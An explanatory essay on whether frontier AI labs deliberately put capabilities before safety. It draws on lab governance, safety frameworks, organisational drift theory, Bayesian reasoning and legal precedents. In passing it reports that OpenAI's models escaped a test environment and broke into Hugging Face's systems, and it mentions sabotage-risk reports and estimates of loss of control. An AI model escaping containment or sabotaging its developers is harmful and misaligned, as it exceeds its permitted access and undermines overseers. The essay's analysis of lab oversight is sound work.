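# Do Frontier AI Labs Have a Top-Down Policy of Putting Capabilities Before Safety? What the Evidence Shows and What Would Prove It

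## What are frontier labs deciding when they weigh capabilities against safety?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each does capabilities work, which makes models more able or gets them to market, and safety work, which aims to keep models from causing harm, whether people misuse them or the models misbehave on their own. Critics, many of them former employees, say that some labs put capabilities first because their leaders have decided to. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, complained in an October 2026 departure essay that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. But Robinson, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, described the problem as one of culture.

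A lab could put capabilities first without its leaders having chosen to. So before asking whether a lab has a top-down policy of doing this, it helps to know which decisions the policy would cover and who could set it.

### Four decisions

Labs weigh capabilities against safety when they decide how to divide computing power, whom to hire and keep, when to release a model and which risks to accept, rather than by choosing between the two in general. If a lab prefers one aim to the other, the preference has to show up in some of those decisions.

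Computing power is the easiest trade-off to picture. Training a large model, running it for customers and experimenting on it for safety all use the same pool of expensive chips, so time spent on one is unavailable for the others. Monitoring a model also takes chip time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and someone had to decide that it was worth using that much computing power.

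Staffing works in much the same way, since many of the people who can do safety research can also do capabilities research. Besides headcount, it matters whether safety staff have their own team and whom they report to. Outsiders can find it hard to tell what a lab has decided. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

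Labs also have to decide how long to delay a model for testing, which takes weeks in which a rival may launch. Most labs have some form of release review, in which a person or body inside the company can approve, delay or block a launch. But labs now have to consider delays well before launch, because a model can do damage while it is still in training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It restarted the largest run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's conversion from nonprofit control.

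Finally, labs must decide which risks to accept. Safeguards never eliminate risk entirely, and labs call what remains "residual risk". How much is acceptable depends on a lab's thresholds for harm, and one company can have several. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

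Often nobody knows whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so accepting a risk can mean accepting a judgement call about a test. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its developers' work.

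These decisions also affect one another. A lab that fixes the launch date and cuts the number of testers accepts more risk, even if nobody discussed the choice as one about risk.

### Who can take them

In an ordinary company, the chief executive makes the decisions and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Some frontier labs have added a nonprofit or trust above the board, a safety committee, or a group of staff who review releases. Major investors seldom decide whether a particular launch goes ahead, but they decide whether to fund the next purchase of chips.

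OpenAI has described its arrangements in the most detail. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for each major model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

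The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company through special voting rights. These let the Foundation appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to the restructuring, directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests, and the committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private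 Gain.

The committee's independence depends partly on whether its members also sit on the company's board. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors do, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, two business leaders whose appointment to both boards the OpenAI Foundation announced in 2026. The exceptions include Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Not For Private Gain raises the more practical worry that the committee consists of part-time directors, with no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them. Without such staff, the directors might not hear about a problem in time to stop it.

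Anthropic has a different outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and can elect a majority of the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and the power to approve the reviewers. The Trust still has more influence through choosing directors than through these rights to information and review.

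No comparable nonprofit or trust oversees the other three labs. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

| Lab | Who takes the final decision on a release | Who can overrule it | Who holds the votes or the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee; the board | The Foundation appoints the directors; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
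| Anthropic | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who answers for the safety framework | The board | The Trust can elect most directors; Amazon and Google are large investors |
| Google DeepMind | Management of the lab and of Google, with internal safety councils | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Alphabet's founders hold a majority of votes |
| Meta | Senior executives under Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg; formally the board | Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes |
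| xAI | Musk and the managers under him | Formally SpaceX's board | Musk holds voting control |

The public record is less clear than the table. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety documents against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described something similar in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The grades are for documents, so a company's actual arrangements may be better or worse than those it has published.

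### Safety frameworks and system cards

Those documents are safety frameworks, in which a lab sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework to have four parts: the lab should identify the risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet; set how much risk it will tolerate and choose measurements that show when a model is nearing that limit; name the safeguards in advance; and settle who decides and who checks.

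A safety framework consists mainly of if-then rules. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the lab must delay release until certain protections are in place. Such rules are binding only if both the condition and the required response are definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the lab kept its word, and mostly they are not. Overall scores for the frameworks ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores.

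Labs write these rules for themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic issued eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary. The law has begun to give these frameworks some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This also gives companies a legal reason to promise less.

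A system card is the report a lab publishes when it launches a model, describing the tests it ran, what they found and which safeguards it added. Robinson led the writing of these reports at OpenAI. A system card is usually the closest the public gets to the record of a release decision, and comparing it with the framework is the obvious way to check whether a lab followed its own rules. But the lab writes it after approving the launch, and can leave out or summarise details to protect trade secrets or security.

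### Where the two aims overlap

Many of a lab's chips and researchers don't belong clearly to either capabilities or safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give answers they prefer. Christiano contributed foundational work on this technique while leading alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI. It also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, and therefore much easier to sell. Customers also pay for models that follow instructions and don't leak secrets. OpenAI goes further and holds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

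This makes it hard to measure a lab's priorities by adding up budgets. A lab that counts all such work as safety will look careful, while a critic who counts only research with no commercial use will find very little safety work, and both ways of counting are arguably defensible.

A bolder claim is that capabilities work is itself a safety strategy, because a careful lab has to stay at the frontier. Anthropic is the lab most closely associated with this claim. The argument is that someone will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, and if they drop out, developers who care less about safety will build the leading systems. A lab at the frontier can also study dangers in the models that actually have them, and governments and rivals listen to it more than they would to a lab two years behind. On this view, money spent on a stronger model is not simply money taken from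 safety. The main objection is that the labs partly create the race they describe. Each careful entrant adds a competitor, which leaves every lab less time for safety work. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since any lab can think itself more careful than its rivals and almost any launch can be justified as necessary for keeping up. A defender could answer this last objection by saying in advance when the lab would let itself fall behind.

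Christiano's reasons for joining the OpenAI board sound similar but assume less, since someone could accept them and still think that nobody should have raced to the frontier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and judged that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano joined anyway, reasoning that a frontier developer can do a good deal by itself, such as strengthening its safeguards, sharing evidence about risk and slowing down where necessary.

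### Two meanings of safety

Labs also use the word "safety" for two rather different jobs. One is protecting the people who use AI products now, for instance by keeping a chatbot from encouraging a distressed teenager to self-harm. The other is preventing catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a system that its makers can no longer shut down. OpenAI listed both new protections for teenagers, in October 2026, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, in November, under its *Safety* news heading.

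Specialists usually separate the severe risks of frontier AI from its other harms. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the bias, privacy and copyright questions covered in the previous edition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, and other policies cover lesser harms. But the classification of a risk can change. In 2025 OpenAI removed AI persuasion from that framework, and a year later it listed "harmful manipulation" among the large-scale risks in the document it wrote for regulators.

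Evidence about how a lab protects its users can still bear on how it handles catastrophic risk, and vice versa, since a rushed launch leaves less time for both. But a company might protect teenagers well and be reckless about biological weapons, or the reverse. A lawsuit over a chatbot's treatment of one user therefore doesn't prove that a lab neglects catastrophic risk, and a lab doesn't answer a question about losing control of its models by pointing to its parental controls.

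## What would count as an explicit policy, and how does it differ from drift?

A policy is a rule that settles cases in advance. A chief executive who launches one model before testers have finished has made a decision about that model, but telling managers that testing may never delay a launch sets a policy, because they then know what to do with later models too. To prove that a lab has a top-down policy, an accuser must show that such a rule existed and that someone with authority set it or knowingly kept it. Showing that the lab usually favoured capabilities isn't enough, because at least five different causes would produce the same pattern.

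### Five explanations

An "explicit" policy most naturally means a stated one, a rule about what takes priority that people with authority have written down or announced. It could appear in a board resolution, a planning memo or a speech to all staff. A mission statement that praises both speed and care would not count, because it doesn't establish which comes first when they conflict. A stated policy can sound like a routine administrative detail. For example, "Safety testing must fit within the launch schedule" puts the schedule first whenever the two conflict.

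Leaders who expect lawsuits have good reason not to write such a policy down. Under an enforced unwritten policy, they apply the rule knowingly and consistently, and people who resist it suffer consequences. Staff may know the rule as well as any written one. The requirement that leaders act knowingly is the difficult one. Critics might fairly call a chief executive negligent for promoting whoever ships fastest without ever considering the effect on safety, but the practice becomes a policy only once the executive understands that effect and continues.

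A conditional policy is a stated rule that lets a lab proceed despite a risk if some condition holds, usually that competitors are proceeding too. For example, a lab might promise to withhold a dangerous model unless a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. The usual defence is that withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can get the same help elsewhere, because the model then adds no marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what other developers' models already pose. Such a rule restrains a lab only when the condition fails, so in an industry where some competitor is always proceeding, it may never restrain the lab at all.

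Drift happens without a rule, when many small decisions gradually shift priorities and nobody decides on the overall result. Competitive pressure consists of incentives from rivals, investors and governments that would push almost any leader towards speed. One test for it is whether the lab would have behaved differently under another leader. Researchers also use formal models of racing to study this question.

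More than one of these explanations can be true at once, partly because competitive pressure is a reason for a lab to favour capabilities, while the other four, such as policy and drift, are ways it comes to favour them. A leader may put a capabilities-first policy in writing because competitors have more or less forced the lab to adopt it. A lab that faced fierce competition can therefore still have had such a policy, and a memo stating the policy doesn't prove that the leader who signed it was the reason the lab raced.

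Drift can also become policy. Suppose testing periods shrink for two years without anyone planning it, and then a manager shows the chief executive a chart of the decline. If the chief executive replies that the shorter periods are fine and should continue, the lab has a policy from that day on.

### Deliberate and emergent strategy

Management researchers have long studied a general version of this problem, which is how outsiders can tell whether anyone intended the pattern in a company's actions. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, place deliberate and emergent strategies at opposite ends of a continuum. At the deliberate end, leaders intend a course of action and the company carries it out. At the emergent end, the company acts consistently over time although nobody intended the pattern.

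They call a strategy perfectly deliberate only if it meets three conditions. Before acting, the organisation must have had intentions precise and concrete enough to leave no doubt about what it wanted. Nearly everyone in it must have shared those intentions, or at least accepted them from the leaders. And the organisation must have carried them out exactly as intended, without interference from markets, technology or politics.

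No frontier lab could meet these conditions in full. Rivals' launches interfere with every lab's plans, and safety staff who resign in protest plainly don't share their leaders' intentions. A lab can still have a policy that many of its staff resent, since leaders can enforce rules that some people would otherwise ignore. The condition about precise intentions is the most useful for judging labs, because an intention has to come before the actions it explains. A memo that ranks launches above testing is much stronger evidence if it predates the rushed launches than if an executive wrote it afterwards to justify them.

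Several of the intermediate types that Mintzberg and Waters describe resemble the explanations above. A planned strategy, which has formal intentions and controls to carry them out, is close to a stated policy. An entrepreneurial strategy is one leader's personal vision, which may never be written down. An imposed strategy comes from outside the organisation, roughly as competitive pressure does. A process strategy is harder to classify, because leaders control matters such as hiring and structure but leave the content of decisions to others. A lab leader who fills the senior posts with people who favour speed may never have to order anyone to hurry. Whether that counts as an enforced unwritten policy depends on why the leader chose those people, which is much harder to document than an order.

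### How drift works

A company can end up in a dangerous position without anyone choosing it. The standard explanation comes from the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) starts from the observation that instructions always leave people some freedom in how and when they do a task, and that people practically never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike just by working according to the rules.

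People use this freedom to try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas, and they keep what makes the job easier. Two pressures give these otherwise random changes a direction. Staff discover for themselves which methods take less effort, and management makes clear which ones cost less.

Rasmussen describes work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or performance becomes unsafe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, so both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, even if nobody wants to approach it. People feel the first two boundaries every day, through budgets and tiredness, but may not notice the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

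Hazardous industries install several defences so that no single failure causes a disaster. But this also means that nothing visible happens when someone skips one of them, so the shortcut seems harmless and becomes normal practice. Meanwhile, people in other departments are taking shortcuts with other defences, and each person's margin of safety depends on what the others have done. Rasmussen argues that under constant pressure to save money, the defences are likely to decay together. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident, and if it hadn't, another would have done so later.

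His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger numbers were too high. Managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and organisations, and each was trying to save time or money in their own area. None of them could see at the time how their decisions combined, though an investigator could work it out afterwards.

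Something similar could happen in an AI lab. A product manager might cut a testing period from three weeks to two because the third week found nothing last time. An engineer might lend the safety team's chips to a training run that has fallen behind. The testers might reuse some results from the previous model to save time, and the monitoring team, tired of false alarms, might raise the alert threshold. Each would assume the other checks were still in place. A lab may be even more prone to this than a shipping company, because it often can't tell where the boundary of safe operation is. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that its test for automated AI research had become partly subjective. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make such boundaries visible to the people working near them, which is roughly what a safety framework should do.

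Safety campaigns counter drift, but in Rasmussen's account they work only while the organisation keeps them up. A lab could therefore sincerely promote safety and still drift. Still, leaders bear some responsibility for drift, since the pressure to cut costs comes largely from them. A chief executive who sets impossible deadlines has not ordered anyone to skip a test, but should expect that someone will.

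For evidence of this mechanism, Rasmussen draws on inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, where organisations crossed the boundary. Organisations that drift towards it and then correct themselves seldom get an inquiry, so it's hard to know how common drift is or how often it ends badly. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which an organisation under pressure to improve its performance moved towards the boundary. That suggests the theory is coherent, but the pressures were built into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how strong they are in a real company.

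Rasmussen describes drift in how work gets done, but leaders can drift too. In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March proposed one way this could happen. Gaba and Joseph (2023) explain in *Content and process*, a review of the research that followed, that Cyert and March saw a company as a shifting coalition of people with different goals who never fully settle their differences. They cope by giving each department its own goal, keeping spare resources so that fewer projects have to compete, and attending to conflicting goals in turn. Managers work on whichever goal is falling short of expectations, then move on to the next when it recovers. This spares them the mental effort and quarrels of weighing the goals against each other.

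A lab that behaved like this would focus on capabilities after a rival's launch and on safety after an embarrassing incident. Its leaders could truthfully say at each moment that they were working on the most urgent problem. But rival launches are frequent and serious incidents have so far been rarer, so capabilities would get most of the attention over the years even though nobody had ranked the two. OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026, the month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, fits this pattern, though a lab following a fixed rule might also have paused.

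Airlines offer some evidence that companies handle safety this way. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, studied how carriers changed their fleets after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Among carriers with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, while those with high profits, which could more easily afford replacements, increased theirs by only 29%, according to the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. They conclude that managers respond most strongly to whichever goal seems more important for the firm's survival, which would mean that neither profit nor safety always comes first.

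Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied the records of large US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports his finding that accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well above or below them. A possible reason is that managers near their target unconsciously pay less attention to safety. INSEAD Knowledge mentions other evidence that safety records worsen when profits are low, which is hard to reconcile with Madsen's finding. Either pattern could arise without anyone giving an instruction. The comparison with labs is loose, because a lab may have no signal comparable to an airline's crash count to show that safety has become the urgent problem.

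### What each explanation predicts

If the explanations are distinct, they should lead us to expect different things in a lab's records. The table shows roughly what we would expect to find at a lab where one explanation dominates.

| Evidence | Stated policy | Enforced unwritten policy | Conditional policy | Drift | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A plan or memo ranks capabilities first | Official papers promise balance; private messages contradict them | A written rule, and a record of someone checking the condition | Many small exceptions; nothing on the overall result | Constant discussion of rivals; other labs' files look similar |
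| Resources | Budgets follow the ranking | Safety teams lose every contest for chips, and complaints change nothing | Safety's share falls when the condition holds and recovers when it lapses | Safety's share slips unevenly, and the total surprises leaders | Safety's share falls at several labs at once |
| Staffing | Official targets reward speed | Objectors lose their posts or influence | Safety staff stay, and argue about whether the condition holds | Posts stay empty; people leave out of frustration | Rivals' offers pull staff towards capabilities work |
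| Release timing | Launch dates hold, by rule | Launch dates hold whatever the tests find | Risky launches follow a rival's | Testing periods shrink a little each time | Launches bunch together across labs |
| A safety reviewer says no | The leader cites the rule and proceeds | The leader proceeds and punishes the reviewer | The leader proceeds only after showing that the condition holds | The objection gets lost or diluted, and sometimes succeeds | The leader proceeds reluctantly, and would wait if rivals did |

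An outsider who sees only the results will struggle to tell which of the table's five explanations is correct, because safety teams tend to end up short of chips and launches tend to come early under all of them. The explanations differ mainly in what leaders knew and wrote, which outsiders seldom see.

A reviewer's refusal to approve a launch is the best test for telling policy from drift. Drift depends on nobody seeing the whole picture. A documented veto puts at least a good part of it in front of one person, who then has to choose between the launch and the objection and can't later claim not to have known. (Whether an objection actually reached the people in charge was a central question in the inquiry into the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.) What happens to the reviewer afterwards also matters. An override on its own might reflect an honest disagreement about one test. Punishing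 the reviewer enforces an unwritten rule by showing everyone else what will happen if they object.

Some overrides are legitimate. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive accept residual risk against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, so a single override would show only that the chief executive had used a published power. Better evidence of a policy would be several overrides, or an explanation that would apply equally to any future objection. But an effective unwritten policy might produce no vetoes at all, because reviewers have learned not to write them. Someone would therefore have to ask the reviewers whether a clean record meant that the lab never launched anything they thought unsafe or that they had given up.

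### An example with invented numbers

Evidence like this seldom proves anything alone, so it helps to have a way of adding it up. Political scientists who study single events, such as why a government passed a particular law, sometimes use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give step-by-step guidance. For two rival explanations the rule is

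odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%.

Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals, not just with the possibility that it is false. They give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a shortage of chips for safety work might seem like strong evidence of an explicit policy if the alternative is a perfectly run lab, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is drift.

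Suppose a lab either has a directive to put capabilities first, whether stated or unwritten but enforced, or has drifted into doing so. Suppose also that the starting odds of a directive versus drift are 1 to 4. All the numbers here are invented and don't describe any actual lab.

| Evidence | Probability under a directive | Probability under drift | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a directive afterwards |
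|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| A safety team gets less computing power than promised | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% |
| A leader overrides a documented veto and punishes the reviewer | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 76% |
| The lab cancels a finished release on safety grounds | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 52% |

The broken promise about computing power is very likely under a directive, but it is nearly as likely under drift, so it barely changes the probability of a directive. The override is less likely than not even under a directive, since reviewers may have learned to keep quiet, but it is ten times less likely under drift, so the probability of a directive rises to 76%. The lab then cancels a finished release. A lab with a directive might do that occasionally, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit, but a lab without one would do it more often, so the probability falls to about 52%. An investigator who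 stopped after the override would have been much too confident that there was a directive. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final figure, provided the investigator counts all of it.

Together, the three pieces of evidence favour a directive by about 4.3 to 1. A reader who began with even odds would end up 81% confident that there was a directive, and one who began at 1 to 9 would end up 32% confident. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. They would count evidence as decisive at a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1, and none of these three pieces comes close.

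The answer also depends on guesses about the evidence. Someone who has worked for vindictive managers might put the chance of a punished veto under drift at 0.1 instead of 0.04, and would end at 30% instead of 52%. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) answers the method's critics with a more hopeful view of what it can do for this kind of research. The method is probably most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who agree that the override happened may find that they differ only about how often ordinary bad management leads to such overrides, and they can then look for evidence about that.

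The example also leaves out mixed cases, such as a lab that has a directive about release dates but whose budgets drift. A fuller analysis would need a separate explanation for each important combination.

### Witnesses who share a source

Much of what the public knows about labs comes from former employees. Fairfield and Charman advise treating their testimony as evidence in the form "this person said X" rather than "X is true." The next step is to ask how likely that person would be to say X if each explanation were true, given what they could have known and what they stood to gain.

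Suppose a former employee reports that the chief executive told managers to put launches before safety. Assume the chance of hearing this is 0.6 if the lab has a directive, and 0.2 if it has only drifted, because the employee might have misread or exaggerated a remark. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise a 20% probability of a directive to 43%. If four more former employees make the same report, the combined ratio is 243 and the probability is 98%, but only if the five reports are independent.

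That would be right only if the five had learned of the instruction separately. If the other four all heard about it from the first, they would probably repeat the story whether or not it was accurate, so their statements would add almost nothing and the probability should stay near 43%. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood of each new piece of evidence must take account of the evidence already counted, so the second witness's statement should be weighed by how likely it was given that the first had already made it. Fairfield and Charman suggest that when similar sources tell a similar story, researchers may do best to count their accounts as a single piece of evidence.

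People can share a source without realising it. Several newspapers may rely on the same leaked memo, or former colleagues may have settled on one version of events in a group chat. A witness may sincerely remember an instruction that they first read about in a news article. Even witnesses who have never spoken to each other may be repeating a rumour they heard at the office. So an investigator should ask each witness how they learned what they are reporting. A manager who attended the meeting and an engineer who separately received a written order to move the safety team's chips would be stronger evidence than a dozen people who had only heard about the meeting from others.

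## How have courts and inquiries told a policy from drift?

Judges and accident investigators often have to decide whether an organisation chose a harmful course or drifted into it, usually from incomplete files and witnesses with something to lose. Courts have had to work out what makes an act the organisation's own, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI labs, although their rules were written for other cases. The American rules below apply to local governments. The Australian one applies to crimes, and favouring capabilities over safety isn't a crime.

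### When a city has a policy

A US law, Section 1983, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. In *Monell v. New York City Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court decided that people could sue cities too, but only if the city's own policy or custom caused the injury. A city is not liable just because it employs someone who did wrong. In *Monell* the policy was easy to find, because New York had a written rule forcing pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it.

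Most cases are harder. Blum (2009), a survey of this area of law, notes that few newly written policies are unconstitutional on their face. Plaintiffs can instead try to prove a custom, a practice "so permanent and well settled" that it has the force of law without formal approval. Teaching slides from the University of Miami School of Law list two further routes: inadequate training or supervision, and a decision by an official with final authority.

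The leading case on final authority arose in 1977, when two deputy sheriffs went to a Cincinnati clinic to detain two employees who had failed to appear before a grand jury. The owner, Bertold Pembaur, refused to let them in. The deputies called their supervisor, who told them to follow the county prosecutor's instructions, and the prosecutor told them to "go in and get" the witnesses. City police then chopped down the door with an axe. The sheriff later testified that his department had no written policy on the matter and that he could not remember officers forcing their way in like this before.

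In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a lower court and held that a single decision can be a policy. The majority reasoned that if the people who set policy order something, the government is equally responsible whether they mean it to happen once or repeatedly. Four justices added a narrower test, which requires that the official responsible for final policy on the subject deliberately chose among alternatives.

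By this standard, a lab could not blame a rogue employee for a launch that its chief executive ordered over the testers' objections. But *Pembaur* establishes only who is responsible for that one decision, not whether the lab has a standing rule.

The same four justices distinguished between using discretion and setting policy. A sheriff who may hire and fire staff doesn't necessarily set the county's employment policy, unless the county board has delegated the power to set it. Similarly, a product manager who cuts a week of testing hasn't set the lab's testing policy unless someone above has delegated that authority.

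Justice Byron White added that officials who break a law binding on them are not making policy, since they have no authority to change that law. By that reasoning, a chief executive who accepts a risk against advice, as OpenAI's rules allow, is still acting for the lab, but one who launches after the board has ordered a halt is breaching the lab's policy.

### When a company's culture is at fault

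Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further. Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and section 12.3 attributes these mental states to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, an official guide to the section, sets out four ways to prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can show that the board took part in the offence or permitted it, or that a senior manager did. In the manager's case, the company has a defence if it proves that it took proper care to prevent the manager's conduct. Prosecutors can also show that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

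Culture here includes any attitude, rule or practice in the company as a whole or in the part where the offence happened. A court can consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to allow it. The same test would be a good way to look for an unwritten policy at a lab. An investigator could ask an engineer who skipped a test what the head of research would have said about it, and why the engineer thought so. An answer like "She overruled the last three people who asked" would be better evidence than a general feeling that management was in a hurry.

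Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be guilty because of its culture when no individual in it is guilty. The legal scholar Eric Colvin reads this broad section as allowing it, but the Attorney-General's Department thinks someone in the company, who may be quite junior, must have had the required state of mind. The Department gives the example of a construction company whose neglect of safety results in a crane driver killing a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. But if its bad safety culture could also count as an intention to kill, there would be no difference between manslaughter and murder.

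The section remains in force, according to Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025), but it has been awkward to use. The government cited the complexity of the whole regime when it asked the Australian Law Reform Commission for the review published as ALRC (2020). Parliament has since created a simpler offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, in force since September 2024. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, says the earlier legislation had proved too difficult to use.

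The table shows which explanations of a lab's behaviour each rule would catch, if it applied to labs at all.

| Rule | What someone must prove | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| *Monell*, official policy | A rule or decision that the city formally adopted caused the harm | Stated policy; conditional policy |
| *Monell*, custom | A settled practice caused the harm | Enforced unwritten policy; drift that has hardened into normal practice |
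| *Pembaur* | An official with final authority deliberately chose the action | Any single order from the top, with or without a standing policy behind it |
| Section 12.3, board or senior manager | They took part in the offence or permitted it, with the required state of mind | Stated, enforced unwritten or conditional policy |
| Section 12.3, culture | The culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or the company never built one that required compliance | Enforced unwritten policy; drift |

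The last column omits competitive pressure because none of these rules excuses an organisation for having a reason to act as it did. The culture provisions are designed to hold companies accountable for drift, so a lab could fail a test modelled on section 12.3 even if its leaders never had a policy of putting capabilities first.

### The tobacco companies' files

Cigarette makers left about as full a record of a deliberate policy as anyone is likely to find. In 1999 the US government sued them under RICO, a law against racketeering, for conspiring to deceive the public about smoking. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. The trial judge's opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), found that the companies had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of this in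 *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), which describes the main evidence.

Some of the documents recorded the plan itself. In 1953 the presidents of five tobacco companies met to discuss growing public fear of cancer and jointly hired a public relations firm. The firm's planning memo recorded their agreement that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others'. The next month they published a joint statement in newspapers across the country, beginning an industry campaign of more than forty years to present the link between smoking and cancer as an open question. Competitive pressure is a poor explanation for this campaign, since the companies had agreed not to compete on the risk of their cigarettes.

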